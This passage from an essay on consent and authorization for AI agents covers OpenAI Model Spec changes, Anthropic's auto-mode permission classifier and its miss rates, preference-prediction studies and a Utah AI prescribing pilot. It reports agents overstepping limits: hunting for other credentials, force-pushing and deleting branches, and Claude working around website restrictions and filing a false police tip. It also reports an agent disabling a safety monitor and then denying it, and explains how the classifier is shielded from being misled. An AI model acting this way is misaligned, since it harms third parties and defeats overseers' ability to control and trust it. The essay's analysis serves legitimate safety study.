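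The revision also changed the rule on side effects. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the new text with the August 2026 version, a model now needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that burden the user much more than the request naturally implies or harm other people beyond what social norms allow. The rule moved from the top level of the Model Spec, which no instruction can override, to the user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, although he reports an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it made no practical difference because of what users could already authorize.

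These levels work a little like Bell's ranking of express, implied and hypothetical consent. Nobody's consent can set aside a top-level rule. A user can set aside a user-level rule, but only by saying so. The lowest level contains guidelines, mostly on matters such as tone, which context alone can change. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly agreed to some swearing. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a default that takes more than context to change. A user may ask the model to argue for one side of a question, but the model shouldn't infer that preference from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

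| Decision | What the model should do | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Going beyond an agreed scope (2025 version) | Get a new yes from the user or developer | Prior approval |
| Causing an unexpectedly large burden or unusual harm to others (2026 version) | Get explicit, specific permission | Prior approval |
| Choosing an unstated detail within the scope (2025 version) | Assume ordinary preferences unless the user has indicated otherwise | Hypothetical consent |
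| Departing from a guideline on tone or format (both versions) | Follow cues from the context | Implied consent |
| Acting on a prediction that the user will think better of a request (2026 version) | Raise the point and let the user decide | Prior approval |

None of the rules in the table lets the model act first and seek approval later.

Earlier wishes are harder to classify. 日本時事新聞 describes a user who has asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks it to order a lava cake. Under the new version, both placing the order immediately and refusing outright are violations. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait a little before deciding. Carter would probably say that the earlier request gave consent in advance to some interference. OpenAI lets the model ask a question because of that request, but not refuse,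 so the user still decides.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A harder case would be an $810 seat, $10 over the limit, for a user who has accepted several small overspends before. The extra cost is small, and the user's past conduct might amount to implied consent, but the 2025 rule allowed no exceptions.

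### How auto mode checks for authorization

A written rule doesn't help if the model misreads the user's request. Claude Code's auto mode adds a classifier, a second language model that decides whether each action may go ahead. Anthropic built it mainly to stop what it calls overeager behaviour, in which an agent is trying to help but does more than the user would approve of. In one case from Anthropic's internal log, an agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. In another, a user of a shared computer cluster said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to somebody else.

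In auto mode, many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can review and reverse those edits afterwards. The user's standing permissions also apply, unless they are very broad. Auto mode suspends a permission to run any Python program, for example, because it would let the most damaging commands through unchecked. The user gave that approval, but it is so broad that it gives little indication of whether they would accept a particular command.

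For the remaining actions, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's proposed and past actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because an agent could mislead it into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. It also doesn't receive the contents of files or web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. A different program scans those and warns the agent. When Anthropic included the explanations and these contents, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When Anthropic removed them and also removed the user's messages, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

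Leaving out the agent's words prevents the agent from persuading the classifier, but it can also hide what the user agreed to. Suppose the agent asks in its own words whether to delete three old folders, and the user replies "yes, go ahead". The classifier presumably receives the reply without the question. If people consent to an action under a description, as O'Neill argues, the classifier lacks the description this user consented to.

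The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, the second reviews the same information using step-by-step reasoning and can reverse the decision. Anthropic reported results for each stage in March 2026.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Real overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial attempts to leak data missed (of 1,000) |
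|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Anthropic accepted the extra misses in exchange for far fewer needless interruptions. If 10 of every 10,000 actions are overeager, the first stage alone would stop about nine of them but also block about 850 harmless actions. Both stages together would stop about eight and block about 40 harmless actions, avoiding about 810 needless interruptions but letting through one more overeager action. That trade is worthwhile if the action only wastes an afternoon, but not if it wipes a company's database.

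The 17 percent is a rough estimate, based on about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic took the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. The same classifier approach missed somewhat fewer, 11 percent, in Anthropic's later experiment with professional testers, but those commands were clearly dangerous. In the real cases, whether an action was acceptable often depended on what the user had asked for.

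When the classifier blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent is supposed to look for a safer method without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the agent must stop and turn to the user. If no user is available, the program ends. This partly addresses the concern of the practitioner who couldn't tell whether Codex was respecting his refusals, since repeated blocked attempts eventually return the decision to a person.

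When an agent delegates a task to a helper, the agent's instructions appear where a user's message would normally be, so a classifier that sees only the helper can't tell that the task didn't come from the user. Anthropic therefore checks the task when the agent hands it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. It then checks the helper's actions again before the results come back.

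### When a related request passes for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed changes to shared code). The agent then force-pushed, which overwrites the shared copy's history. The classifier treated the request as permission for this, although the user hadn't mentioned it. In other cases, it gave too much weight to the user's earlier approval of one similar action.

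The classifier's instructions require actual consent. The classifier must check whether the user authorized the action itself, and it is not enough that the action relates to the user's goal. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. So when the classifier allows the force-push, it is in effect treating the words "clean up" as implied consent.

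That finding would sometimes be correct. On some teams, tidying a pull request normally ends with a force-push to the programmer's own branch, and a user who knows this and asks for the tidying has also asked for the force-push. The law of actual authority similarly covers steps incidental to what the principal requested. But if the user has no such practice, or doesn't know how the agent tidies things, the request doesn't express agreement to overwriting anything. One could then claim only that the user would have agreed if asked, which is hypothetical consent.

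Matching the request to the general purpose of the action isn't enough for the classifier to establish hypothetical consent. It would have to assess whether this user would still agree, knowing that the history would disappear. The user might want a tidy pull request but care more about keeping the history.

If the user had watched the agent force-push in response to the same request last week and then repeated the request, that would be evidence of implied consent, unlike a survey showing that most programmers would accept a force-push. Anthropic tried to correct the mistake by changing the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

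In one case from the same log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, and a programmer may have some on their own computer and others on a server that colleagues use. The agent listed the branches on the server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the local branches.

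The user had approved a deletion, but not which branches to delete. The agent already had a list of them, and could have made the approval specific by showing the user the list and asking one question. OpenAI's 2025 rules recommend the same approach when a user wants old promotional emails deleted. The assistant offers to archive the emails instead, so that the user can recover any it shouldn't have touched, and to show a list of newsletters before unsubscribing from them.

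Later ratification would work poorly here, partly because the user can waive only their own complaint. They might look at the remaining branches, find nothing missing and say "thanks", while a colleague who was using one of the deleted branches has lost a week's work.

### Predicting one person's choices

A better classifier might use each user's history to estimate what that user would permit. Patient preference predictors are designed to make similar estimates about medical treatment, and researchers have tested the same idea on opinions and everyday choices.

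In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions from a large social survey as that person. The model matched about 69 percent of the person's answers. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched 81 percent of their own earlier answers. The model was therefore about 85 percent as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing the original answers.

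The 85 percent figure is easy to misread, since the model still got nearly a third of the answers wrong. People gave the same answer two weeks later 81 percent of the time, so what someone "would have said" may depend on the day one imagines asking. Better models can't fully solve this problem for hypothetical consent.

A larger set of tests was less encouraging. For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a language model that person's answers to a long series of earlier questions. They then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, which means the twin's answers account for about 4 percent of the variation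 between people.

The detailed personal data helped the twins capture some differences between people but did little to improve predictions of anyone's exact answers. If the same is true of permissions, replacing OpenAI's average, reasonable person with a model of the individual might help less than expected. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, so a system that acted on such predictions would make more mistakes about everyone else, including people with unusual wishes.

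The two studies reached different results partly because they tested different kinds of responses. Many questions in the social survey concern settled opinions and habits, which a two-hour interview is likely to reveal. The new studies included experiments in which people reacted to situations they hadn't discussed before, and a request for permission is usually more like those experiments than the survey. Both studies used models that are now old, so current ones may do better. Neither study measured whether a model can predict what someone will let an AI do with their money or files.

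An assistant's average accuracy also isn't enough to decide whether it should act without asking. With the values used earlier for the $900 seat, where a wanted seat is worth 10 and an unwanted one −50, buying without asking is worthwhile only if the traveller is more than 83 percent likely to want it. An assistant that is right 69 percent of the time shouldn't buy on the basis of an ordinary prediction. It would need to know which of its predictions are unusually reliable, and these studies mainly measured how often the models were right overall.

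### Actions that affect people who never agreed to anything

Even a perfect prediction of the user's wishes would not settle cases in which an agent affects someone else. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported several such cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During testing and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

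In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". Fortune reported the case in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The Anthropic staff who ran the test had authority over the test and Anthropic's computers. They had no authority to let anyone mislead a murder investigation, so reading and approving the tip wouldn't have made it acceptable. It could have harmed the detectives who might have followed it up, the victims' families and anyone who came under suspicion as a result. The company credit card case raised the same problem, but there the travel assistant could ring the employer's travel desk, while no one person could have agreed for everyone affected by the tip.

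Hypothetical consent doesn't justify the tip either. A police department might agree to a test it knew about and could label, but that is consent to a different act. The police also couldn't ratify the tip under agency law, because Claude wasn't acting for them. They could forgive Anthropic, which would end their own complaint, but for two months they didn't know there was anything to forgive. German law requires a neighbour who steps in uninvited to tell the owner as soon as he can, and prompt notice seems more necessary when the intervention was a mistake.

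The low impact is relevant to how serious the incident was, but it doesn't show that the action was permissible, just as the skill of Mohr's surgeon didn't give him permission to operate on her left ear. The police were also lucky that the tip ended up as spam. Neither Claude nor Anthropic had arranged that, and a more convincing tip might not have been treated the same way.

An agent that deletes the wrong branches after a vague request has guessed badly at what people want. Working around a restriction is different, because a restriction is close to a refusal and leaves no gap for the agent to fill with a guess. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's new rules forbid a model to get around prohibitions by delegating or acting indirectly. The rules also tell the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if it appears to be in a test, unless someone explicitly instructs it otherwise.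 This second rule is useful when a model in an evaluation can reach a real website and cannot reliably tell that it is real.

Later review also depends on an honest report. Constantin mentions an OpenAI agent that disabled a safety monitor and later denied it. OpenAI disclosed the incident the week before the new Model Spec came out. A person who approves an agent's work on the basis of a false account has ratified something other than what the agent did. Later ratification therefore requires records that the agent can't alter, even if nobody reads most of them.

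### From approval to later review in Utah

Developers and regulators can move from one standard to another over time. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatment without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards, and after that they check a weekly sample.

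The physician oversees the AI and can confirm that a cream is suitable, but the patient still has to agree to use it. The pilot changes when a professional checks the AI's judgement, but the patient must consent beforehand at every stage.

Acne creams are a sensible place to try later review. A physician who spots a poor choice a day later can tell the patient to stop, and the patient will usually have suffered little more than irritated skin. In the terms of the earlier model, most of the harm is reversible, so later review loses little compared with prior approval. The short list of treatments also limits how bad a mistake can be. Waiting a day to review would be much riskier for a drug whose first dose can do lasting damage.

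A hundred patients are too few to detect rare errors reliably. If one prescription in 200 is seriously wrong, there is a 61 percent chance that the first 100 patients include no such case, so the AI would probably reach the second stage with a clean record. The chance that all 500 patients include none is about 8 percent. Checking every decision up to the 500th patient therefore gives much better evidence than the first stage alone, as long as the physicians read the later cases as carefully as the early ones.

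That condition may not hold. Anthropic's testers caught few dangerous commands, and fewer still after many requests. A physician who has agreed with the AI 90 times in a row may also start to skim. Doctors reviewing prescriptions have professional duties that the testers didn't, so they may do better. The pilot's organisers could find out by occasionally inserting a prescription they know is wrong and seeing whether the physician rejects it.

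The weekly samples serve a different purpose: they can reveal a repeated fault in the system, but they give an individual patient very little protection. If the AI eventually writes 200 prescriptions a week and a physician reads 20 of them, any one bad prescription has a one in ten chance of being read. But if the AI makes the same mistake once a week, the physician has a 65 percent chance of seeing it at least once within ten weeks.

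The 90th patient receives a prescription that a physician has already approved. The 450th may start using the cream before a physician has reviewed the case, and a physician will probably never review the 5,000th patient's case. Even if all three describe the same symptoms and agree to the same treatment, their risks differ, so each would need to know whether and when a physician will review their case to give informed consent.
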